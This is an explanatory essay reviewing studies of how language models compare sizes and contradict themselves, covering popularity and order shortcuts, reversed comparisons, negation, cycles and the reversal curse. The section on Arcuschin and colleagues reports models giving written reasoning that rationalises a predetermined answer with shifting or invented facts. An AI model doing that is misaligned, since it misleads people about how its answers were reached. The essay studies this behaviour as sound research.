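GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could compare two objects, but it also answered questions that make no sense. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker reports that it got four out of five weight comparisons right, wrongly answering that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. When he asked how many eyes his foot has, it answered two, and it answered that the sun has one. Lacker had started each session with a few ordinary questions and answers, with no nonsense questions among them. He notes that other users soon found opening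 examples that made GPT-3 handle nonsense better.

### When fame passes for size

A model can also look as if it has learned sizes when it has only learned which things people write about most. More people write about Russia than about Malta, and Russia is bigger, so a model that always picked the country more people write about would be right much of the time.

In *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, Runge and Hovy (2020) found signs of this problem in eight methods for representing an *entity*, such as a place, person or company, as a list of numbers. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the lists for pairs of places, then tested whether it could tell which place had the larger area or population. If it could, the lists presumably contained information related to size.

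A large version of BERT did best, scoring 76.1 for area and 79.4 for population, where guessing would give roughly 50. But many of the pairs compared a country with a village, and a system can get those right if it can tell the two apart. When Runge and Hovy paired places of the same type, the scores dropped to 70.8 and 76.0. The drop was larger for some of the other methods.

Matching the types did not remove the effect of fame. In 60 to 70% of the pairs for area and population, the larger place also had more links from other Wikipedia pages. For pairs of organisations compared by revenue, the one with the higher revenue had more links 65% of the time. A rule that always chose the entity with more links would therefore have scored close to the 70.8 that the best method achieved for area.

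The lists of numbers also contained fairly good information about links. When one entity had at least ten times as many links as the other, the classifier could usually tell which, scoring 92.7 with the large version of BERT. Runge and Hovy say only that the classifier may have used fame to judge size, and this result doesn't prove that it did. To separate fame from size, a test would need as many pairs in which the more famous thing is smaller as pairs in which it is larger.

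### Asking for the numbers as well as the choice

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked each model which of two things was bigger, and separately asked it for the size of each. If a model gives the right sizes but picks the wrong object, not knowing the sizes cannot explain its mistake.

Suppose a model gives the length of the Danube as 2,850 km and the Rhine as 1,230 km, both roughly correct, but then answers that the Rhine is longer. Its answer contradicts its own numbers, which could never happen with the size store from the previous section.

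The questions compared ten kinds of thing: rivers by length, mountains and buildings by height, cities and countries by population, stadiums by capacity, universities by student numbers, chemical elements by atomic number, peppers by hotness, and famous people by social media following. There were up to 1,000 entities of each kind. Each entity appeared in at least two pairs, one with a partner from the smaller half of its kind and one with a partner from the larger half, so the test included both close and easy comparisons. The researchers expected that few of the pairs had been compared directly on the web.

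The researchers asked about each pair using six wordings, three asking for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and put the two names in both orders, for a total of 12 questions per pair. They told the models to answer with only a name. They asked for each number in three ways, such as "How many kilometers long is the Nile river?", and kept the answer to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

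They then calculated three percentages:

- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of the model's choices that are correct.
- *Numerical accuracy* is the share of comparisons that would be correct if someone simply compared the model's numbers.
- *Internal consistency* is the share of choices that agree with the model's numbers, whether or not those numbers are right.

In the example of the two rivers, the model would fail on pairwise accuracy and internal consistency but pass on numerical accuracy. Numerical accuracy doesn't require exact numbers, because a model that estimates every river at twice its real length would still rank them perfectly.

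Lehmann and colleagues tested ten publicly downloadable models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. In every model, numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have compared more pairs correctly if they had always followed their own numerical estimates.

The smallest models chose barely better than chance, and pairwise accuracy rose with model size. The accuracy of the models' numerical estimates tracked model size less closely. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave numbers that ranked entities more accurately than those of some much larger models, but they did worse than those models when asked to choose directly.

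Two details of the method may have made the models' numerical answers look slightly more accurate than they were. If a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth. They also dropped questions for which a model gave no usable answer. Llama3-8B was affected most, losing 11.4% of its numerical replies on average and nearly half for one kind of entity. But the dropped questions don't explain why the models' choices were worse than their numbers, because the researchers compared both on the same remaining questions.

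### Which cues pulled the choices away from the numbers?

Lehmann and colleagues looked for three cues that have no logical connection with size: popularity, measured by page views; the order in which the question mentioned the two names; and co-occurrence, meaning how closely a name is associated with words like "longest" rather than words like "shortest".

The measure of co-occurrence is a more refined version of checking whether an object turns up more often near "big" or near "small". The researchers took word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar ways. For each kind of entity, they averaged the vectors of five words for large values to get **v⁺** and of five words for small values to get **v⁻**. An entity with the vector **e** then gets the score

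cos(**e**, **v⁺** − **v⁻**)

The cosine is high if the name's vector points in the direction of the "large" words, but this score can easily produce wrong rankings. It ranks the Red Fort in Delhi, which is 33 metres high, above the Colonius, a 266-metre tower in Cologne, and the jalapeño above Pepper X, which is about 150 times as hot.

Popularity and co-occurrence often predict the right answer, as Runge and Hovy had found for links. The more popular country had the larger population in 68% of the pairs, and the more popular river was longer in 61%. But the more popular chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of the pairs, because lighter elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are more familiar.

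To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues recorded whether popularity, order (whether the question named the larger entity first), co-occurrence and the model's own numbers each favoured the right answer to a question. These four yes/no properties can combine in 16 ways, and the researchers selected the same number of questions for each combination. As a result, each cue was right half the time and was no more likely to be right when another cue was.

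For each cue, they then calculated the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model is right on half of the balanced questions and has a ratio of 2 for order, it is right about 67% of the time when the larger entity is in the position the model tends to choose, and about 33% of the time when the larger entity is in the other position. The researchers always reported the ratio for order as a number above 1, because position can favour either name.

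Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order made more difference than whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence, and both effects appeared in models of all sizes. In the largest models, the ratio for the model's own numbers rose to about 1.5.

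The evidence for order is stronger than the evidence for popularity or co-occurrence. Balancing the questions separates the effects of the properties the researchers measured, but some other property of famous names could still cause part of the effect. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the results for popularity and co-occurrence, but only a strong one could explain those for order in the smaller models. Balancing also left few questions for some kinds of entity, such as countries, where it kept fewer than 300 of roughly 4,700 questions for every model.

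### How well did the shortcuts predict the choices?

The researchers next checked how many of a model's choices they could predict without asking it for any numbers. They trained a *logistic regression*, a simple statistical method that combines a few facts into a probability, to predict whether the model would choose the first or the second name. It used which entity was more popular and which was more closely associated with words for large values. Because it predicted the position of the chosen name, it could also learn a general tendency to choose one position.

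| Model | Choices that the shortcuts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 59% |
| OLMo2-1B | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 70% |
| Llama3-8B | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% |
| Mistral-24B | 64% |
| OLMo2-32B | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% |

For the smallest models, these shortcuts predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The shortcuts predicted 59% of Llama3-1B's choices and 60% of OLMo2-1B's, so both models must have contradicted their own numbers in at least about 40% of cases. Choosing at random would contradict them in 50%.

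In the largest models, the numbers were the better predictor of the models' answers. The comparison implies that the two models with 32 billion parameters must have followed their numbers in more than about 65% of cases, and the true rate could be considerably higher.

Even a model that always answered correctly would be fairly predictable from popularity, because popular things are often bigger. Averaged over the ten kinds of entity, popularity would predict about 62% of its choices, if we guessed that it would choose the less popular of two chemical elements. The table's 65% for the largest models is hardly higher, so it does not mean that they used shortcuts for 65% of their choices. The balanced questions are better evidence that shortcuts affected these models, because popularity doesn't help predict the right answers to those questions.

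When a model's numbers and the shortcuts pointed to different entities, the model was usually right if its choice agreed with its numbers and usually wrong if it agreed with the shortcuts. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B often followed the shortcuts, which explains how they could choose poorly even though their numbers were good.

When the numbers and the shortcuts favor the same entity, a model's choice doesn't show which of them influenced it. Lehmann and colleagues therefore took the questions on which the choice, the numbers and the shortcuts all agreed, and swapped the order of the two names. Many smaller models then changed their choices, so their right answers had depended on the order. In larger models such as OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about 30% of the choices stayed the same even though the shortcuts now predicted the opposite. For about half, both the choice and the shortcuts' prediction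 stayed the same, so those cases don't show whether the numbers or the shortcuts influenced the choice.

The larger models were also more selective about when they used their numerical estimates. They were more likely to use them when the estimates for the two entities were far apart, and more likely to follow the shortcuts when the estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. Lehmann and colleagues found that the average gap between the two estimates was 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values are spread) larger when a 32-billion-parameter model followed its estimates than when it followed the shortcuts. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

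Relying on another cue can be sensible when an estimate is poor. A person who has no idea how long two rivers are may reasonably guess that the famous one is longer. Lehmann and colleagues make a similar point and argue that larger models did better mainly because they were better at using their numerical estimates when those were reliable. Their analysis shows only that this ability is correlated with better performance, and they did not directly examine what happens inside a model.

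The sun is billions of times wider than a foot, so even a very bad estimate would give the right answer. On this evidence, a model with 32 billion parameters should be more likely to use its own numerical estimates to compare the sun and a foot than to compare two rivers of similar length. For the smallest models, the size of the gap made almost no difference, so they might do little better on the sun and the foot than on the rivers. The experiment didn't test this, because it included neither the sun nor any household object.

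### What changed when the models reasoned first?

The results so far come from models that had to answer immediately. Many newer models can first write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. To compare two rivers, the obvious steps are to recall each length and see which is greater. A model that always did this should never contradict its own numbers.

Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, letting each write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' numbers rose nearly as much. The gap between the larger and smaller models narrowed.

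The researchers also repeated the test with balanced questions. Reasoning first made the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence negligible in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the effects of popularity and co-occurrence stayed about the same, and order mattered less but still had a decisive effect.

Some contradictions remained in all three. When the researchers read a sample of the reasoning, they found that some models appeared to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers and then produced numbers to support it. Some skipped the reasoning, and some ran out of tokens before answering. In other cases, the numbers in the reasoning differed from those the model had given when asked directly.

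A choice that contradicts a model's own numbers isn't always wrong. When asked for the heights directly, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier, a mountain in France. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so the model's answers put the mountains in the wrong order. But when asked which was lower, it used heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 metres in its reasoning and correctly chose Mount Davis. The choice counts as inconsistent because the researchers compared it with the first pair of heights.

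The same model used a less reliable method to compare two rivers, the Breg and the Krka. Its reasoning left open which river was about 70 km long and which was about 30 km. The model then reasoned that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that a longer river can have more such features, so it chose the Breg as the shorter. This was correct, but the argument is a version of the popularity shortcut and would fail for a short river with a famous waterfall.

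The sample of reasoning is weaker evidence than the balanced questions, because the researchers found these patterns by reading and did not count them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reasoning changed which answers these models chose, but little evidence of how it changed them.

### Results on newer models

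A search of preprints found no repeat of this experiment by other researchers and no version of it on the leading models of 2026, although either may exist elsewhere, so it would be wrong to apply the error rates above to those models. Greater size and reasoning both reduced the effect of the shortcuts, which is some reason to expect current leading models to do better, but how much better is unknown.

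The nearest recent result comes from a different task. *CueClash* (2026) asks models that accept pictures as well as text which of two pictured things is taller, or whether an object would fit through a gap. The leading models were right 76 to 86% of the time, but their answers tended to follow how large things looked in the picture, especially when the question was whether something would fit.

An object that is too wide for a gap can look narrower than the gap if it is farther from the camera. A simple program that adjusted apparent width for distance was right on 87 to 97% of such cases, while GPT-5.5 was right on only 47 to 50%. Ignoring distance here is the same error as concluding that the sun is bigger than Alpha Centauri A because it covers more of the sky.

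The researchers ran each model only once and used a low reasoning setting for the leading models, so a higher setting might have given better results. When the researchers left out part of the test material, Claude Opus 5.5 showed no such tendency in its judgements of height, though some remained in its judgements of fit. No model did better than chance when given only the text of the questions, so the answers had to come from the pictures. *CueClash* is therefore evidence that appearances can still mislead a leading model about size, but it does not test what such a model has learned about the sizes of the sun, a foot or an egg yolk.

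## Do models contradict themselves when a comparison is turned round?

A tester can catch some wrong answers about size without knowing any sizes. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the Breg longer than the Krka?" and "Is the Krka longer than the Breg?", someone who has never heard of either river can tell that one answer is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find mistakes in answers that nobody could check directly, such as forecasts. For example, GPT-4 predicted that sports records would go up and down over the years, although a record can only improve.

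The answers to comparison questions constrain one another in three ways. Swapping the two things being compared reverses the answer, unless they are exactly the same size, in which case both answers are "no". Negating the question, as in "Is it false that the sun is bigger than my foot?", reverses the answer whatever the sizes. Comparisons of size are also *transitive*, so if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, A must be bigger than C.

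### What a contradiction proves

Suppose that a tester asks a model about n pairs of things in both orders, and that the two things in each pair differ in size. If the model gives the same answer in both orders, exactly one of those answers is wrong. Let c be the share of pairs in which this happens. These pairs contain cn wrong answers, and there are 2n answers in all, so the share of wrong answers is at least

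cn / 2n = c/2

If 20 out of 100 pairs are contradictory, at least 20 of the 200 answers (10 percent) are wrong. The tester can work this out without an answer key, but cannot tell which answer in each contradictory pair is wrong.

The true error rate may be much higher, because a model can get both questions in a pair wrong without contradicting itself. If c is the share of pairs in which the model contradicts itself and w is the share in which it gets both questions wrong, the error rate is c/2 + w. Since w cannot exceed 1 − c, the error rate lies between c/2 and 1 − c/2. A model that always says "yes" has c = 1 and is wrong half the time. If c = 0, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

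Answers to three questions can also contradict each other. A model might say that the sun is bigger than my foot, my foot is bigger than an egg yolk, and an egg yolk is bigger than the sun. These answers form a *cycle*, so at least one must be wrong. They cannot all be wrong, because the opposite answers would also form a cycle.

A system can avoid every such contradiction and still be wrong every time. Suppose a programmer mistakenly makes the size store answer "yes" when the first width is smaller. It will then answer that my foot is bigger than the sun, an egg yolk is bigger than my foot, and an egg yolk is bigger than the sun. These answers are consistent with one another, but all of them are false. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose answers describe a world in which every country is at the North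 Pole and covers one square metre.

Real models make consistent mistakes too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, along with reworded, translated or otherwise changed variants. They scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Still, only about 6% of answers with high agreement were wrong, compared with about 34% of the others. The same questions are counted many times, so these percentages are less precise than the large counts suggest.

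### Answering "yes" to both questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested reversed comparisons on a large scale. They used 29 sets of facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of lakes. One question was "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" They also asked it with the two cities swapped, and asked both versions with "smaller" instead of "larger".

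The researchers wanted hard questions with clear answers. They kept only people, places and works whose fame ChatGPT-4o rated 5 or below on a scale of 1 to 10, and they required at least two web sources for each value. The two values in a pair had to differ by 5 to 25% of the full range for that kind of fact, which excluded near-ties and comparisons as easy as the sun and a foot.

Ambiguous questions were a bigger problem. The area of a city depends on where one draws its boundary, so a model that answers "yes" in both orders may be using two reasonable meanings of "area". ChatGPT-4o checked each question for ambiguity, then checked that giving the same answer in both orders would be a contradiction. Over five rounds, three of the researchers inspected samples and tightened these checks. Measured rates of self-contradiction fell from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5% in the last,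 so it is easy to mistake ambiguity for self-contradiction.

The final set had 4,834 pairs, or 9,668 questions, and "yes" was the right answer to half of the questions. Each model answered every question ten times and was told to think step by step first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then read the responses and recorded the answers.

A pair had to meet three conditions to count:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. If all 20 responses were "yes" or "no", this means that at least 15 of them were the same.
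- Across all questions of the same type, such as those asking whether one book is shorter than another, the model's share of "yes" answers was at least 5 percentage points away from one half.
- The question that the model did worse on was one where this general lean favoured the wrong answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues take such pairs as a sign that the written reasoning does not show how the model reached its answer, so they call them *unfaithful*.

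| Model | Pairs that met the threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
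| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking with up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking with up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues count 15 frontier models, treating the three settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as separate models. They also tested a sixteenth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to predict text. It contradicted itself more often than Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was also trained on examples of good answers, so this extra training is probably not the main cause of the contradictions.

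These rates leave out some contradictions. A pair with 14 "yes" answers and 6 "no" answers falls short of the threshold, as does a pair in which the model contradicts itself in the opposite direction from its usual lean. At least 5 of the 20 responses in a counted pair must fail to give the right answer, so GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% implies that at least 3.4% of all its responses failed to do so. This is lower than c/2, about 6.7%, because the threshold allows a minority of the responses to differ from the rest.

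The lowest rates are the hardest to interpret. When one of the researchers inspected 300 pairs that had passed the checks, about 2% still seemed ambiguous. Nine of the rates in the table are below 2%, so ambiguous questions could explain all of those contradictions, though this seems unlikely. Some pairs may also have met the threshold by chance. For eight models with low rates, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question in the pairs they had counted, and on average 76% of those pairs still met the threshold.

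Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04 to 0.25%, or from 2 pairs to 12, with a larger thinking allowance. With the smaller allowance, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With the larger one, that fell to 6.5%, and for some of the remaining questions it invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no". In a separate test, letting models answer "N/A" had mixed results. ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49 to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, without extended thinking, rose slightly.

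The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

### Rationalisation or unreliable recall?

In one pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer, the model put that book at over 800 pages in seven of ten responses. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 and answered "yes". When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it again put that book at about 700 pages, but it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 in all ten responses and again answered "yes". Each answer is consistent with the page counts given for it, but the two counts for *The Great Hunt* differ by about 200 pages.

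Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model leans towards "yes" or "no" for a whole type of question before it reasons, then produces facts that support that answer. They call this *implicit post-hoc rationalisation*. It differs from the preference for the first or second name that Lehmann and colleagues measured.

The rival explanation is that the model retrieves different facts on different occasions. Lehmann and colleagues noticed that the same model sometimes gave different numbers for different prompts, even when it had no answer to justify. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out this explanation.

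Random variation between runs cannot explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently did not know when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came out. Asked directly five times with extended thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. If it had picked a date in the same random way for every question, it should have put the film before *Taal*, a Hindi film from 1999, about equally often whichever film the question asked about. But when asked whether *Taal* came out later, it answered "yes" all 25 times, which put *Puratchikkaaran* first. When asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it answered "yes" 23 of 25 times, which put *Taal* first.

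This example doesn't rule out a subtler version of the rival explanation. Asking whether a film came out "later" may make the model more likely to produce a late date for that film, even if it hasn't already chosen an answer. Both explanations then predict the same shift in dates.

Cases where a model changes its argument but not the facts it states are better evidence for rationalisation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no". When the places were swapped, many of its responses argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the facts didn't in a median of 18% of those pairs. Only the facts changed in a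 median of 52%, and in those pairs either explanation could be right.

The researchers also examined Llama 3.3 70B's internal values while it was still processing the prompt. From these values, a simple statistical model could predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often Llama would say "yes" to different types of question, including types the statistical model had not seen. The lean is therefore partly present before the reasoning starts. Showing that it causes the answers would require changing those internal values and checking whether the answers change too.

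Some contradictions look more like slips than rationalisations. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out which of two places in Syria was farther south, then gave the wrong final answer in seven of ten responses. In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's unfaithful pairs, an automatic classifier found answers that did not match the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the boundaries between their categories are imprecise.

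### Adding "not"

Models generally handle a single "not" in a yes/no question, but do worse with several negations. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. One question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that the ground is wet whenever it rains. Its variants include "Is the ground not wet?" and "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"

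GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, and 98.7% of variants simply reworded in the passive voice. It scored 94.6% on variants with the opposite answer, such as "Is the ground not wet?", and 84.6% on double negation. Its worst result was 72.4%, on variants that replaced a rule, such as "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", with its logically equivalent *contrapositive*, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".

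It got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions. Gu and Chen call this figure family consistency, but it is a *set score*, the share of groups in which a system answers every variant correctly. Unlike the test for contradictions, a set score requires an answer key, and a model that gave consistent but wrong answers to all five versions would fail. The other models' set scores ranged from 86.6% for GPT-5.4 to 96.9% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model designed for reasoning.

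With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini's set score rose to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6% because two large changes cancelled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on questions with several nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

Some of these failures don't show brittleness, because the variants are harder for people too. One variant puts three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals and asks whether the result is true. Many people who know that cats are mammals would have to count the negations, and some would miscount. Gu and Chen did not test people, so their results don't show how far the models fall short of human performance.

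A single "not" causes more errors when the model has to supply its own answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a reasonable reply. Among questions the model had answered correctly without the "not", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

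The open models that Yoon and colleagues examined repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, though one might expect a model that is surer of the capital to exclude it more easily. Inside four of these models, the researchers found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens another answer of the same type, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. The researchers' questions are unusual, and a person might take "not" for a typing error, so these rates probably overstate how often models ignore a negation in ordinary use.

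### Cycles

To look for cycles, Lin and colleagues gave 12 models sets of 20 items with dates and asked which of two items came first, covering every pair in both orders. For each answer, they drew an arrow from the item the model said was earlier to the other item. If the answers are consistent, the items can be put in an order where every arrow points forwards. The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backwards in the best order their method could find, divided by the number of pairs. A model that contradicted itself on every reversed pair would score 100%. The method may miss the best order, so the scores are upper limits.

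On three sets of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1 and 10%, GPT-4o between 1 and 14%, and o4-mini between 4 and 15%. Five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored between 23 and 84%. But a large model could also be inconsistent, as Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored between 21 and 63%.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models could link facts into a chain. They invented a map and asked about the relative positions of places on it. GPT-4o's answers never conflicted with the map when the prompt gave every place's coordinates. When the prompt gave only the position of each place relative to the next, about 73% of its answers were wrong in the east–west direction and 72% in the north–south direction. Given the same information, o4-mini made no east–west errors and about 3% north–south errors, so GPT-4o's errors were not due to a lack of facts.

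A model can produce few cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and still contradict itself on many documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examines models that choose the better of two summaries of the same document. Each document had 16 summaries, which make 560 possible groups of three. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the groups, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. The actual rates were 0.8 to 4.1%, but 33 to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Cycles were most common when the summaries were of similar quality.

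A choice between two similar summaries has no measured right answer, so a cycle may reflect a near-tie rather than a factual mistake. Models' answers also vary from run to run, which can produce a few cycles by chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows for this variation by testing moral judgements against statistical models of transitive choice, and still finds that they often fit no single ranking.

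*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) checks whether the probabilities a model assigns to related statements obey logical rules. Scores for transitivity often fell as models grew, but the paper cautions that this does not mean larger models are worse at reasoning overall.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse, an older finding about language models, is a different problem from failing to reverse a comparison, though the two sound similar. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

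The reversal curse differs from a reversed comparison, where the question supplies both names and the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the reversal curse, the fact stays the same and the model has to recall a missing name. A model that cannot name the director lacks knowledge but hasn't contradicted itself, so the c/2 bound doesn't apply.

The cause seems to be partly how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which has a different training objective. In one test, GLM got about 80% of reversed facts right and Llama got none. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on facts in one direction leaves the values needed for the other direction at zero. The simplified model is like the answer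 table, which needs a separate entry for each order of a question.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their recall of reversed facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model with ordinary training on invented facts failed to reverse them even after many attempts, while one trained to reason before answering recovered some. The models were much better at reversing facts given in the prompt than facts they had learned in training.

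## How much do scores fall when test questions are slightly changed?

Besides reversing comparisons, researchers have slightly changed the questions in well-known tests of reading, arithmetic, mathematics and programming, and compared models' scores before and after. The results show how often a model that answers a question correctly fails on a close variant, although none of these tests is about the sizes of feet and stars.

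Scores can fall on the variants for reasons other than brittleness. The variants may be harder or more ambiguous than the originals, or the answer key may be wrong. A model may have memorised the originals during training, which makes its first score too high. Strict marking can also reject a right answer phrased in an unexpected way.

### The set score

A tester who asks several variants of each question can report both an average score and a set score, which counts a question as correct only if the system answers every variant correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of reworded questions, recommends reporting the average, a strict score of this kind, and the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording.

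The set score falls faster than accuracy. If a system gets each question right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k questions in a group right with probability

p × p × ... × p = pᵏ

If a system answers 90% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get every question right in 81% of pairs, 59% of groups of five and 35% of groups of ten. Set scores from tests with different group sizes are therefore not comparable. A low set score also doesn't prove that a system misunderstands anything, since a person who made careless slips at random on a tenth of the questions would also score about 59% on groups of five.

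In practice, errors are rarely independent. Suppose a test has 100 groups of five questions and a system gets 50 of the 500 questions wrong. If the wrong answers fill ten groups, the set score is 90%. If no two wrong answers fall in the same group, 50 groups contain an error and the set score is 50%. A system that does well on some topics and badly on others tends towards the higher figure. When questions come in pairs with opposite answers, a system that gives the same answer to both always gets exactly one wrong, which pushes the set score below what independent errors would give.

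### Tests from 2020 to 2024

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wrote variants for ten existing tests. Each *contrast set* is a group of slightly edited versions of one question, most of which have a different right answer from the original. The writers knew the tests well and did not check their edits against a model while writing, because that would have biased the variants towards that model's weaknesses.

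One of the ten tests was BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. According to one paragraph, every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The original question is whether the president lives there, and the answer is yes. The variant is whether George Washington lived there, and the answer is no.

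A RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on 339 variants. The variants formed 70 groups, and in 59.0% of these the model answered both the original question and all its variants correctly. If its errors had been independent and the groups equal in size, that share would have been only about 17%, so the errors were concentrated in certain groups.

The question about Washington is arguably harder than the original, because it requires knowing that Washington was president before Adams. But added difficulty doesn't explain all the drops that Gardner and colleagues found. On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning about a passage, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. In a sample of 100 variants, it scored 67.5 on those that needed an extra reasoning step, 53.2 on those that reversed part of the meaning (for example, by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and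 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. These subsamples are small, but if difficulty alone were the cause, the variants with an extra step should have had the lowest score.

*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) contains about 4,000 pairs of common-sense statements, each with one true and one false statement. For example, it is true that someone who wants to read books at night should turn on the lights, but replacing "read books" with "see stars" makes the statement false.

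| Model | Accuracy | Both statements right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| BERT-base | 51.8% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% |

BERT-base gave the same answer to both statements in about 78% of pairs, and so got one of them wrong. UnifiedQA-3B did this in about 40% of pairs and people in about 3%. These shares are twice the difference between the two columns. Because BERT-base did this so often, its set score was lower than guessing would produce, even though its accuracy was slightly higher than guessing would produce.

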